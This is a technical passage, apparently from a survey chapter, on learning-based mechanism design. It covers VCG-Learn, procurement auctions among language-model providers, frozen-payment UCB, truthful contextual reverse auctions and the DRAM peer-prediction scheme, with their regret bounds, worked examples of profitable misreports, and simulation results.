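In the dynamic pivot mechanism, payments go to the planner, but partners in a joint project would rather keep the money among themselves. The mechanism in Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the budget by keeping payments among the agents. When an agent's report changes the others' expected total future payoff, she receives the amount of the change, or pays it if the change is negative. The other agents cover these payments. Revisions to a correct forecast average zero, so if she is honest, the others expect to pay nothing on balance and cannot gain by trying to influence what she receives.

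Balancing the budget weakens the incentive guarantee. The forecasts are correct only if everyone shares the prior and reports honestly, so honesty is best for an agent only when the others are honest too. In *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Csóka (2021) identifies the solution concept as perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy must be best given her beliefs and the others' strategies. The policy must still be optimal. The payments make each agent care about total welfare, so she would want to correct any mistake that reduced it.

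### Learning values from reports without a prior

In *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) assume no prior. One of their examples is a cloud provider that gives each customer a service level on a shared cluster. A customer does not know in advance what a service level is worth to her, but she can measure afterwards how much it helped her business.

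In each of $T$ rounds, the seller chooses an outcome, which determines what each of $n$ agents receives, and charges each agent a price. Agent $i$ then observes a random reward whose mean is her value, between 0 and 1, for what she received. She reports a reward to the seller. As in the pay-per-action mechanism of Nazerzadeh and colleagues, the seller never sees the true reward, so an agent could lie in every round.

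Kandasamy and colleagues define three regrets relative to the VCG mechanism with known values. Welfare regret $R^{w}$ is the total welfare lost. Agent regret $R^{a}$ is the amount by which the agents' combined utility falls short of what VCG would give them, and seller regret $R^{s}$ is the same for the seller. VCG regret is

$$R^{\text{VCG}} = \max\{\,n R^{w},\; R^{a},\; R^{s}\,\}.$$

Prices cancel in welfare, so $R^{w} = R^{a} + R^{s}$. If the seller overcharges, seller regret falls and agent regret rises by the same amount. Taking the maximum prevents a mechanism from scoring well by favouring one side. The factor $n$ appears because each agent's utility under VCG is total welfare minus an amount that does not depend on her own values, so losing one unit of welfare can lower every agent's utility by one unit.

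### Why prices are costly to learn

Kandasamy and colleagues prove that for $T \geq 128n$, every mechanism has a VCG regret of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{50}\,(n-1)^{4/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

on some instance, even if all agents report honestly. With ten agents and a million rounds, this is about 3,700. The welfare bound of the same order for agents with known values came from the need to keep them honest, but here the cause is the difficulty of estimating prices.

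To see why, suppose two customers can share a machine, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. Either customer could instead have the machine to herself, which would be worth either 0.5 or $0.5 + \varepsilon$ to her and nothing to the other. Sharing is best in both cases if $\varepsilon$ is small. But the VCG price depends on what each customer would get if the other were absent, so each should pay nothing in the first case and $\varepsilon$ in the second.

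The seller can tell the cases apart only by sometimes giving one customer the whole machine, which loses almost 0.5 of welfare each time. As in Devanur and Kakade's revenue bound, the seller must either run about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of these trials or set prices that are wrong by order $\varepsilon$ in every round. When $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, the total loss is of order $T^{2/3}$ either way.

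The bound shows that a mechanism cannot have low welfare regret and also divide the welfare between seller and agents as VCG would. It does not rule out welfare regret of order $\sqrt T$, because a seller that cared only about welfare could stop these trials as soon as it was confident that sharing was better.

### How VCG-Learn works

The mechanism that Kandasamy and colleagues propose, VCG-Learn, runs in stages and does not need to know $T$.

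1. Stage $q$ begins with $K$ free rounds, the minimum number in which every agent can try every possible allocation once.
2. In the next $\tfrac56 K\sqrt q$ rounds (rounded down), the seller adds a confidence bonus to each agent's average reported reward for each allocation and chooses the outcome with the highest total.
3. The seller charges VCG prices computed from upper and lower confidence bounds on the agents' values.

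With one item and ten agents, $K$ is 10. The first stage has 10 free rounds and 8 others, while the hundredth has 10 free rounds and 83 others. In a run of one million rounds, about 3 per cent are free.

The designer chooses whether the seller learns from the free rounds only, as in explore-then-commit, or from all rounds, as in UCB. The designer also chooses who bears the uncertainty about prices. The seller can charge agent $i$ a high price by using the highest plausible estimate of what the other agents would get without her and the lowest plausible estimate of what they get with her. Swapping the highest and lowest estimates favours the agents, and the seller may even have to pay them.

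The table gives upper bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of different allocations an agent can receive, and $V$ is the highest possible welfare in a round.

| | Learning from free rounds only | Learning from all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Most an agent can gain by lying | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| What others must do for this to hold | Anything | Draw their reports from fixed distributions |
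| Most an honest agent can lose on average, with prices that favour agents | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt{ST}$ |
| The same, with prices that favour the seller | $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $n\sqrt{ST}$ |
| Welfare regret | $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $n\sqrt{ST} + VK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| VCG regret | $n^2K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $n^2K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

VCG-Learn is therefore approximately truthful, in that an agent's total gain from deviating from truthful behavior grows more slowly than $T$. Kandasamy and colleagues call this asymptotic truthfulness because the gain per round tends to zero. The mechanism is also asymptotically individually rational, meaning that an honest agent's average loss per round tends to zero. Its VCG regret matches the lower bound in its dependence on $T$ but not on $n$.

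Incentives to report honestly are stronger when the seller learns only from free rounds. An agent's reports then affect only the seller's estimates of that agent's values, and the agent does best when those estimates are accurate. An agent who already knows her values can submit them once at the start, which makes honesty exactly optimal. If an agent is still learning her values, honest reports produce noisy estimates, and a lie could help by moving an estimate closer to the truth. The size of the estimation errors limits this gain.

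When the seller learns from all rounds, agents' reports also affect which outcomes it tries again, as bids do under UCB. The guarantee then holds for an agent only if its rivals' reports for each allocation come from a fixed distribution. Honest rivals' reports do, so honesty is an approximate equilibrium.

These guarantees are informative only for very long runs. With one item, ten agents and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent could receive at most a million over a million rounds, and the bound on the gain from lying is about 410,000. The bound falls to 0.01 per round only after about 170 billion rounds. If the seller learns from all rounds, the bound is about 62 times as large. These are worst-case limits, and the actual gains may be far smaller, but Kandasamy and colleagues did not measure them. Their simulation, with ten agents, one item and 3,000 rounds, compared regret instead, which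 was lower throughout when the seller learned from all rounds.

### Language-model providers with unknown costs

In September 2026, Rontogiannis and colleagues applied related ideas to a platform that buys answers from providers of language models. A provider's cost per query depends on the user's task, because some tasks need longer answers. The provider learns its average cost only by serving queries, so its truthful bid changes as it gains experience. In the contextual procurement auctions of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, suppliers know their costs.

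The platform grades each answer between 0 and 1 and looks for the cheapest provider whose average score is at least $q_{\min}$. Let $c_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost of a query, $N$ the number of providers and $m_i$ the number of queries that provider $i$ has served. The platform uses the confidence radius

$$\beta(m) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{2\pi^2 N m^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is a permitted probability of error. It works as follows.

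1. Each provider serves one query and receives $c_{\max}$.
2. Before each later query, all providers submit new bids. A provider is eligible if its average score plus $\beta(m_i)$ is at least $q_{\min}$.
3. If any eligible provider has served fewer queries than a quota, the platform picks one of these providers at random and pays it $c_{\max}$. The quota grows in proportion to $t^\alpha$, where $t$ is the number of the query and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.
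4. Otherwise the platform picks the eligible provider with the lowest $b_i - c_{\max}\beta(m_i)$ and pays it the critical payment, up to a limit of $c_{\max}$.

The radius appears twice because each query gives the platform one more score and the provider one more observation of its own cost. A provider that has served few queries may be better than its scores show and have lower costs than it bid, so the platform allows for both errors. The user pays for these trials, whereas B paid for her own in the licence example. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that future payment rules might shift some of this cost to the providers.

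### The assumption behind honest bidding

Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider does best by bidding its current estimate of its average cost, whatever strategies the other providers follow. This holds for a provider that counts its profit as payments minus its estimated costs, does not know how many queries remain or how its rivals' costs and scores are distributed, and judges each strategy by its worst case.

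The result depends on this assumption. The current query might be the last, so no strategy can guarantee more than the best possible profit from that query. Bidding the cost estimate achieves this profit because the critical payment does not depend on the provider's own bid. This bid also never produces an estimated loss on later queries. The theorem extends truthfulness from a single round to the whole run by assuming that providers give no weight to likely later gains. Such providers also have no reason to bid below their estimates to learn more about their costs.

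A provider that expects the run to continue may gain by lying about its cost. In an example from the same paper, two providers give equally good answers at costs of 0.1 and 0.2, with $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and each has served one query. The table shows the next two queries if the cheaper provider bids honestly and if it bids 0.3.

| Cheaper provider's bid | Query | Winner | Payment | Cheaper provider's profit |
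|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | Cheaper | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | Dearer | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | Dearer | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 4 | Cheaper | 0.51 | 0.41 |

As with UCB and second-price charges, losing one round shrinks the rival's bonus and improves the next price. If the cheaper provider then returns to honest bidding, everything after query 4 is unchanged, so it keeps an extra profit of 0.31. The user pays 0.81 for the two queries instead of 0.61.

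The provider does not need to know how long the run will be. It gives up 0.10 on query 3 for a chance to gain 0.41 on query 4, so lying raises its expected profit if it thinks query 4 has more than a 24 per cent chance of arriving. It does need some idea of its rival's cost and bidding, but on a platform with thousands of queries for the same task, it could probably estimate both well.

Rontogiannis and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that does not rely on worst-case reasoning. If all other providers bid their cost estimates, then with high probability a provider's gain per query from any deviation is below a bound that tends to zero as the run gets longer, even if providers know the number of queries and count actual costs. Honest bidding is therefore an approximate equilibrium, as in VCG-Learn when the seller learns from all rounds.

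### What the user pays

If providers bid their cost estimates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the platform sends all but a vanishing share of queries to the cheapest qualified provider. The average payment approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers, which is the payment in a second-price auction with known costs and qualities. The average error shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, at the best choice of $\alpha$, $2/3$.

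Over the whole run, this adds up to an error of order $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in VCG-Learn and for a similar reason. The right price depends on the second-cheapest provider's cost, which that provider learns only by serving queries that should have gone to the cheapest.

The guarantee weakens gradually as bids become less honest. If every bid stays within $d$ of the provider's cost estimate, the average payment ends up within $d$ of the same target. The platform still finds the cheapest qualified provider if that provider's cost is more than $2d$ below every other qualified provider's cost.

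Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated the platform in runs of 70,000 queries, using recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models. Nine providers answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and four answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The researchers estimated costs from listed prices on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, by assuming that every provider charges 25 per cent more than its cost.

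| | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified providers | 3 of 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Queries until the cheapest qualified provider was the most used | About 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Its share of queries at the end of the run | 96% | 97% |
| Average payment at the end, compared with its listed price | 51% higher | 10% lower |

Competition explains the difference in payments. On GPQA, the second-cheapest qualified provider's cost was only 18 per cent above the cheapest one's, which kept the price down. On GSM8K, the nearest qualified rival was much more expensive and the cheapest provider collected the difference, so a user would have done better to pay the listed price.

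Learning was slower on GPQA because one unqualified model fell only 0.037 short of the required score. The platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude it. The theoretical limit on queries served by that model was about 63,000, so the bounds are conservative.

In the main experiments, all simulated providers bid their cost estimates. Further runs let bids differ from the estimates by limited amounts and gave similar results, but no provider searched for a profitable misreport. The experiments therefore test how well the platform learns and what users would pay if providers were honest, but not whether providers would bid honestly.

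## Freezing prices while UCB keeps learning (2025 to 2026)

When suppliers know their own costs, a buyer can fix prices early and then learn only whom to hire, which limits how much suppliers can gain by lying. Chen and colleagues proposed this in July 2026 for a buyer whose needs change from round to round.

Their main application is electricity. A grid operator pays firms to cut consumption or hold power in reserve, and the value of each firm's help depends on the weather and the load on the network. The model has $n$ suppliers and $g$ such situations, called contexts. Supplier $i$ has a private cost $c_i$ per job, which is between 0 and 1 and the same in every context. She reports a cost $b_i$ once, before the first round. In each round the buyer sees the context $x$ and hires one supplier or nobody. Hiring supplier $i$ brings a random value between 0 and 1 with unknown mean $\mu_{i,x}$,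 and the buyer sees this value only for the supplier it hired.

The benchmark for regret is still buying from the best supplier or from nobody, but the best choice now depends on the context, so the buyer must learn $ng$ values.

### The exactly truthful mechanism

Chen and colleagues start with explore-then-commit. For $M$ rounds the buyer chooses suppliers without looking at their reports and pays 1 for each job, which covers any cost. It then stops learning. In each later round it hires the supplier with the highest $\hat\mu_{i,x} - b_i$, where $\hat\mu_{i,x}$ is the average value measured during exploration, and pays her the critical payment

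$$\hat q_{i,x} = \hat\mu_{i,x} - \max\left\{0,\; \max_{j\neq i}\left(\hat\mu_{j,x} - b_j\right)\right\}.$$

If this is negative, the price is zero. Suppose a battery owner reports a cost of 0.30 and a factory, which can pause production, reports 0.20.

| | Hot day | Mild day |
|---|---|---|
| Battery's measured value | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Factory's measured value | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Battery's surplus | 0.50 | 0.20 |
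| Factory's surplus | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Hired | Battery | Factory |
| Payment | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The battery owner would win hot days with any report below 0.40 and mild days with any report below 0.15. She could win both by reporting 0.10, but she would then be paid 0.15 for mild-day jobs that cost her 0.30. If the factory had reported 0.70, hiring it would lose money even on hot days, so the battery would compete only with the option of hiring nobody, and its owner would receive 0.80.

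The mechanism is exactly truthful, and an honest supplier never loses money on a job. Its regret is of order $M + T\sqrt{ng/M}$ up to logarithms, and setting $M = (ng)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ gives regret of the same order as $M$. With three suppliers, three contexts and a million rounds, the buyer explores for about 20,800 rounds. The bound assumes that every context comes up often enough during exploration. A heatwave that happens once in several years would violate that assumption, and the buyer would have no reliable price for it.

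### Frozen-payment UCB

Chen and colleagues designed frozen-payment UCB to lower the regret by letting the buyer keep learning after it has set the prices.

1. Each supplier reports a cost.
2. For $M$ rounds, the buyer chooses suppliers without looking at the reports and pays 1 per job.
3. It computes the prices $\hat q_{i,x}$ from these rounds with the formula above and never changes them.
4. In each later round it hires the supplier with the highest
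$$\hat\mu_{i,x}(t) + \sqrt{\frac{C\log(2Tng)}{N_{i,x}(t)}} - b_i,$$
or nobody if all these scores are negative. Here $N_{i,x}(t)$ counts supplier $i$'s earlier jobs in context $x$, $\hat\mu_{i,x}(t)$ is their average value and $C$ is a constant of at least 2.
5. It pays the frozen price and uses the result to update the averages in step 4.

When reports are honest, regret is of order $M + \sqrt{ngT}$ up to logarithms. Exploration can therefore last about $\sqrt{ngT}$ rounds without changing the order of UCB's regret. In the case above, that is 3,000 rounds instead of 20,800.

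Under UCB with second-price charges, an agent could improve her next price by losing a round, because the rival's new sample changed it. Freezing the prices prevents this. A supplier's own report never affects her price, so a false report can only change how often the buyer hires her.

### How a false report can still pay

Suppose there is only one context, A's work is worth 0.8 and B's 0.7, and both have a cost of 0.3. Suppose also that exploration happened to set A's price at exactly the correct value, 0.4. As in the earlier examples, the bonus is $0.5/\sqrt n$, results don't vary, and each supplier starts with one trial. Over 1,019 rounds, an honest A does 1,000 jobs and B does 19. If A instead reports a cost of 0.1, the buyer samples B only 3 times, so A gets 16 more jobs at a profit of 0.1 each, for a gain of 1.6. This lie does no harm. It raises welfare by the same 1.6, because those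 16 jobs would otherwise have gone to the weaker supplier.

Errors in the frozen prices cause more serious problems. Suppose now that A's cost is 0.42, so B is the better supplier by 0.02, and exploration overstated A's value by 0.03. A's frozen price is then 0.43 instead of 0.40. An error of this size is ordinary. With two suppliers and a million rounds, each supplier gets about 707 trials, and if each trial either succeeds or fails, the standard error of the price is 0.023.

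UCB soon corrects its estimate of A's value and gives most jobs to B. With $C = 2$, an honest A gets about 46,000 of the million jobs, at a profit of 0.01 each. If she reports 0.30, she gets nearly all of them, which raises her profit by about 9,500 and lowers welfare by about 19,000.

Explore-then-commit would misestimate A's value in the same way, but it uses that estimate both to set the price and to choose the winner. An honest A would win every later round at 0.43 and have nothing to gain from lying. Frozen-payment UCB uses different data for the price and the winner, so the two can be inconsistent.

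The frozen price can also be too low. Suppose A is the better supplier, with a cost of 0.38 and a frozen price of 0.37. If she reports honestly, she wins most jobs at a loss, so she would do better to overstate her cost. Frozen-payment UCB is therefore not individually rational in every run, although the bound on the gain from lying also bounds an honest supplier's expected loss after exploration.

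### The limit on the gain

Let $\eta$ be the largest error in any of a supplier's frozen prices. Her benchmark is what she would earn with correct prices and the best allocation. Whatever she reports, she earns at most $\eta$ per round more than this benchmark. If she reports honestly, she earns at least the benchmark minus $\eta$ per round and minus what UCB's wrong choices cost her. Over $T$ rounds, she can therefore gain at most $2\eta T$ plus the cost of those wrong choices by misreporting.

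Price errors are of order $\sqrt{ng/M}$. To bound the wrong choices, Chen and colleagues assume a margin $\rho$: in every context the best option, given the reports, leads every other by at least $\rho$. The total gain from any misreport is then at most of order

$$\frac{ng}{\rho^2} + T\sqrt{\frac{ng}{M}}$$

up to logarithms. With $M$ near $\sqrt{ngT}$, fixed $n$ and $g$, and a margin of at least order $T^{-3/8}$, this is $T^{3/4}$ in total, or $T^{-1/4}$ per round. They show that small gaps are unlikely when costs and values vary smoothly.

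The margin condition seems to be unnecessary. The proof counts a loss of up to 1 for each wrong choice, but an honest supplier loses much less when the options are close. If UCB passes her over when she is best, she misses a profit, at the correct price, equal to her lead over the next option, and welfare in that round falls by at least as much. If UCB hires her when she is not best, her loss at the correct price is again no more than the welfare lost. Her total loss from UCB's wrong choices is therefore at most UCB's regret, which is of order $\sqrt{ngT}$ for any set of reports. This is smaller than the term for price errors, so the $T^{3/4}$ limit holds without a margin.

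Chen and colleagues also prove that no mechanism with frozen critical payments can do much better. Their instance has one supplier, whose work is worth about a half. After $M$ trials the price is still wrong by order $1/\sqrt M$. Consider two possible costs, one just below the value of her work, so that the buyer should hire her, and one just above it. The price is the same for both because it does not depend on her report. If it is higher than both costs, the supplier with the higher cost gains by reporting the lower one. If it is below both, the supplier with the lower cost gains by reporting the higher one. The buyer can remove the temptation only by hiring equally often after either report, which causes regret. For any such mechanism, the possible gain plus a constant times the regret is at least of order

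$$M + \frac{T-M}{\sqrt M}.$$

The table gives the resulting rates for fixed $n$ and $g$, with values for a million rounds that leave out constants and logarithms.

| Mechanism | Exploration | Regret | Limit on total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 | 0 |
| Frozen-payment UCB, short exploration | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ = 1,000 | $T^{3/4}$ = 31,600 |
| Frozen-payment UCB, long exploration | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 | $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 |

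The long-exploration version, which Chen and colleagues call balanced, has the same regret rate as explore-then-commit but a weaker guarantee, so a buyer comparing the two on these rates has no reason to choose it.

The lower bound covers only prices computed from rounds that ignore the reports. Bid resampling is outside this class. It achieves regret of about $\sqrt T$, and suppliers gain nothing on average by lying, but it relies on very large random payments, whereas frozen prices never exceed 1 per job. Chen and colleagues say the next step is a payment rule that uses later data without letting a supplier's report influence that data.

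### The experiments

Chen and colleagues simulated three suppliers and three contexts. The table gives average regret over 40 runs, with standard errors in brackets. For the strategic-reports column, they searched over reports from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, together with the true costs, and let the search use information about how each run would turn out.

| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest | Frozen-payment UCB, strategic | Explore-then-commit, honest |
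|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370.3 (2.1) | 804.6 (324.4) | 711.6 (1.6) |
| 100,000 | 412.2 (1.9) | 650.6 (226.0) | 1,123.0 (2.0) |
| 200,000 | 451.1 (2.3) | 454.7 (2.7) | 1,786.4 (2.5) |
| 500,000 | 499.5 (3.3) | 502.0 (3.4) | 3,288.6 (2.4) |
| 1,000,000 | 528.3 (3.3) | 531.1 (3.5) | 5,235.3 (4.5) |

In the shortest runs, strategic reports more than doubled the average regret, raising it above that of explore-then-commit. The large standard errors suggest that a few runs with badly wrong prices account for most of the increase. From 200,000 rounds onwards, strategic reports added less than 1 per cent.

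These results provide little evidence about the hard cases, because the best supplier leads by at least 0.25 in every context. The lower bound concerns suppliers whose costs are close to the price at which they should lose the job, and this instance has none. The theorem limits how much suppliers gain by lying, but the table shows lost welfare instead.

The wide gaps also make the comparison with explore-then-commit misleading. Choosing a supplier at random loses about 0.251 per round in this instance, so explore-then-commit's 20,800 exploration rounds lose about 5,225, almost all of its regret. In the million-round runs, frozen-payment UCB explored for only 1,000 rounds, which is enough to identify the best supplier in each context almost every time when the gaps are this wide. Explore-then-commit with 1,000 exploration rounds would have had a regret of about 251, less than half that of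 frozen-payment UCB, and would have been exactly truthful. A buyer can safely shorten exploration only if it knows in advance that the gaps are wide, as the tolerance in Δ-UCB assumes.

### Whether suppliers would ignore the gain

Babaioff and colleagues first objected to approximate truthfulness when criticizing the pay-per-action mechanism of Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra. They argued that agents may tell large lies for small gains and may expect others to lie, and warned that the outcome could be unpredictable and far from optimal.

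The point about large lies applies fully to frozen-payment UCB, because nothing in the mechanism penalizes a bigger lie more than a smaller one. A's price does not depend on her report, so in the example with a price of 0.43, a report of 0.10 serves her about as well as 0.30.

The objection that others may lie is weaker here than it was against the pay-per-action mechanism, whose guarantee assumes that the others are honest. Chen and colleagues' bound on a supplier's gain from lying holds whatever the other suppliers report. The bound on welfare regret, however, assumes that everyone is honest.

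The low regret of frozen-payment UCB depends on suppliers forgoing gains that may be many times larger than the regret. The usual reply is that agents may ignore small gains. At a million rounds, a limit of order $T^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03 per round, for jobs worth up to 1, but a supplier's single report can bring her a total of up to the order of 31,600. The ratio of this total to the regret is $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 at a million rounds and 100 at 100 million.

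A better defence is that suppliers report before exploration begins. In the example, A profits from her price of 0.43 only if she foresees it. The price was just as likely to be 0.37, and with one rival the errors roughly cancel on average. Chen and colleagues' lower bound assumes that suppliers see the exploration results before they report, so it does not show that a supplier without this information could gain as much.

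Some suppliers could gain without it, though. Suppose A has two rivals who are tied. The buyer subtracts the higher of their measured surpluses from A's measured value, and the higher of two noisy measurements is too high on average. With values of 0.7 for the rivals and a million rounds, A's price is about 0.011 too low on average. If her cost is just below the correct price, she can expect to lose money by reporting it honestly and can avoid the loss by overstating it. She needs to know only that her rivals are close. This error shrinks at the same rate as the others, so her total gain can still be of order $T^{3/4}$.

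### A truthful auction for language models

In *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026) aimed for exact truthfulness with regret of order $\sqrt T$. The buyer is a user who sends each query to one of $n$ language model providers. $d$ numbers describe the query, and the expected quality of a provider's answer is a weighted sum of them, with weights the user must learn. Providers know their costs and report them once.

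The allocation rule is close to Abhishek and colleagues' SupLinUCB-S, which eliminates trailing agents in stages and learns only from designated turns. A provider's score is now her estimated quality plus a confidence bonus, minus her virtual cost. As in 2D-OPT, the virtual cost includes the profit that the user must leave to providers. The user computes payments by resampling the reports upwards, towards a known ceiling.

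Patra and colleagues measure regret against the provider with the highest quality minus virtual cost. An auction can have zero regret by this measure and still lose welfare. Suppose provider A's answers are worth 0.90 at a cost of 0.30, and B's are worth 0.85 at a cost of 0.40. If the user believes that A's cost is uniform between 0 and 1 and B's between 0.30 and 0.50, their virtual costs are 0.60 and 0.50. Quality minus virtual cost is then 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the benchmark chooses B, although A's surplus (quality minus actual cost) is higher by 0.15. Chen and colleagues therefore object that this regret is not a realised loss of welfare, payments or buyer surplus. It is meaningful on average over the possible costs, because expected virtual cost then equals expected payment in an exactly truthful auction that leaves no profit to a provider at the cost ceiling.

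Chen and colleagues also question two steps in the proof that the rule is monotone.

- Patra and colleagues argue that the quality estimates do not depend on the reports, because the order of designated providers is fixed. But the user learns about a designated provider only if she has survived the earlier stages for that query, and the reports help to decide this.
- They argue that when one provider lowers her report, every provider who survived before still survives. But her lower report can raise the leading score, and other providers may then fall too far behind.

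The second step is easier to repair. Monotonicity requires only that a provider who lowers her report survives at least as long. With fixed estimates she does, because her score rises by at least as much as the leader's. The first step is an obstacle because the counterexample to SupLinUCB-S applies here too. Patra and colleagues' paper appeared five months before Chen and colleagues' criticism and contains no argument that rebuts it.

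The resampling step has a separate flaw, which would matter even if the allocation rule were monotone. With probability $m$, Patra and colleagues replace a report $b$ with a single uniform draw between $b$ and the ceiling $\bar c$, and add $(\bar c - b)/m$ to the payment for each job. As in the auction with a single lowered bid, this bonus matches the original allocation rule, not the resampled one. Suppose a provider with a cost of 0.3 wins one job with any report below 0.6, the ceiling is 1 and $m = 0.1$. She gains 0.300 on average by reporting honestly and 0.312 by reporting zero. Raising the report to $\bar c - (\bar c - b)\,u^{1/(1-m)}$ instead, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, corrects the flaw because it has the same effect as repeated draws.

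The stated regret bound is of order $n^2\sqrt{dT\log T}$, although the last line of the proof contains a further logarithmic factor. In the main simulations, with four providers, five features and 100,000 queries, the stated bound is about 38,000 before multiplying by the proof's constant of 40. Patra and colleagues averaged 40 runs with two kinds of random noise, and regret per query fell towards zero in both. They generated the queries, qualities and reports at random, so the simulations involved no language models and no providers trying to profit by lying.

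### Learning payments with a safety margin

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a different mechanism, which keeps agents truthful with high probability while its regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. In its setting, an employer asks $N$ workers to label the same images. Looking at an image costs a worker $c$ in effort. She could guess without looking, or report a label other than the one she saw. The employer usually doesn't learn the right label, so it pays each worker according to how her report compares with another worker's. Regret is the amount the employer pays beyond the workers' cost of effort.

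Suppose each image shows a cat or a tiger with equal probability, two workers who look at it are each right 90 per cent of the time, and looking takes effort worth 0.1. If both report honestly, they agree on 82 per cent of images. A worker who receives 5/32 (about 0.156) for agreement and pays the same for disagreement then earns exactly 0.1 on average, which just covers her effort. Guessing earns her nothing on average, and misreporting loses money. If the workers are right only 80 per cent of the time, an honest worker earns 0.056 on average, which is less than her effort is worth.

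An employer who knows only that accuracy lies between 80 and 90 per cent can raise the stake to 0.278, so that honest work pays at least 0.1 across the whole range. If accuracy is in fact 90 per cent, the employer overpays by about 0.078 per worker per image. As reports accumulate, the range narrows and the employer can lower the stake.

Han and colleagues' mechanism, DRAM, does this in epochs. At first, an outside expert supplies the right labels and the employer pays workers for matching them. Each later epoch is twice as long as the one before. At its start, the employer uses all past reports to estimate how often workers' labels match, then sets payments that make honesty each worker's best choice for every match rate within the estimate's margin of error. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, these payments keep every worker truthful in every round, and regret is then of order $N\sqrt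 T$ up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with this guarantee can achieve a lower order.

DRAM's lower rate does not contradict the bounds for auctions. Devanur and Kakade's $T^{2/3}$ bound on lost revenue holds even for auctions that are truthful only with high probability, so the lower rate must come from DRAM's different setting. There, every worker labels every image, so the employer loses nothing by exploring. The workers also care only about the current round, and an advertiser or supplier who ignored later rounds would have no reason to manipulate UCB with second-price charges either. Honesty is also best for a worker only if her colleagues are honest, whereas a truthful auction makes it best whatever the others do.

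The employer can protect itself against a wrong estimate by raising the stakes, since a higher stake only makes honest work more attractive. A buyer with frozen prices cannot protect itself by erring in one direction, because a price that is too high gives suppliers who should lose a reason to understate their costs, and one that is too low gives suppliers who should win a reason to overstate them.

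Han and colleagues simulated three workers who chose among three labels for each image and were right 68 to 72 per cent of the time. In 1,000 runs of a million images each, neither lying nor guessing would have paid better than honesty in any epoch. The starting period took up about a tenth of each run, although in theory its length grows only as $\log\log T$. The simulated workers always reported honestly, and the check considered only the payoff from a single round, so it did not test whether workers could gain by misreporting now to raise their later payments.
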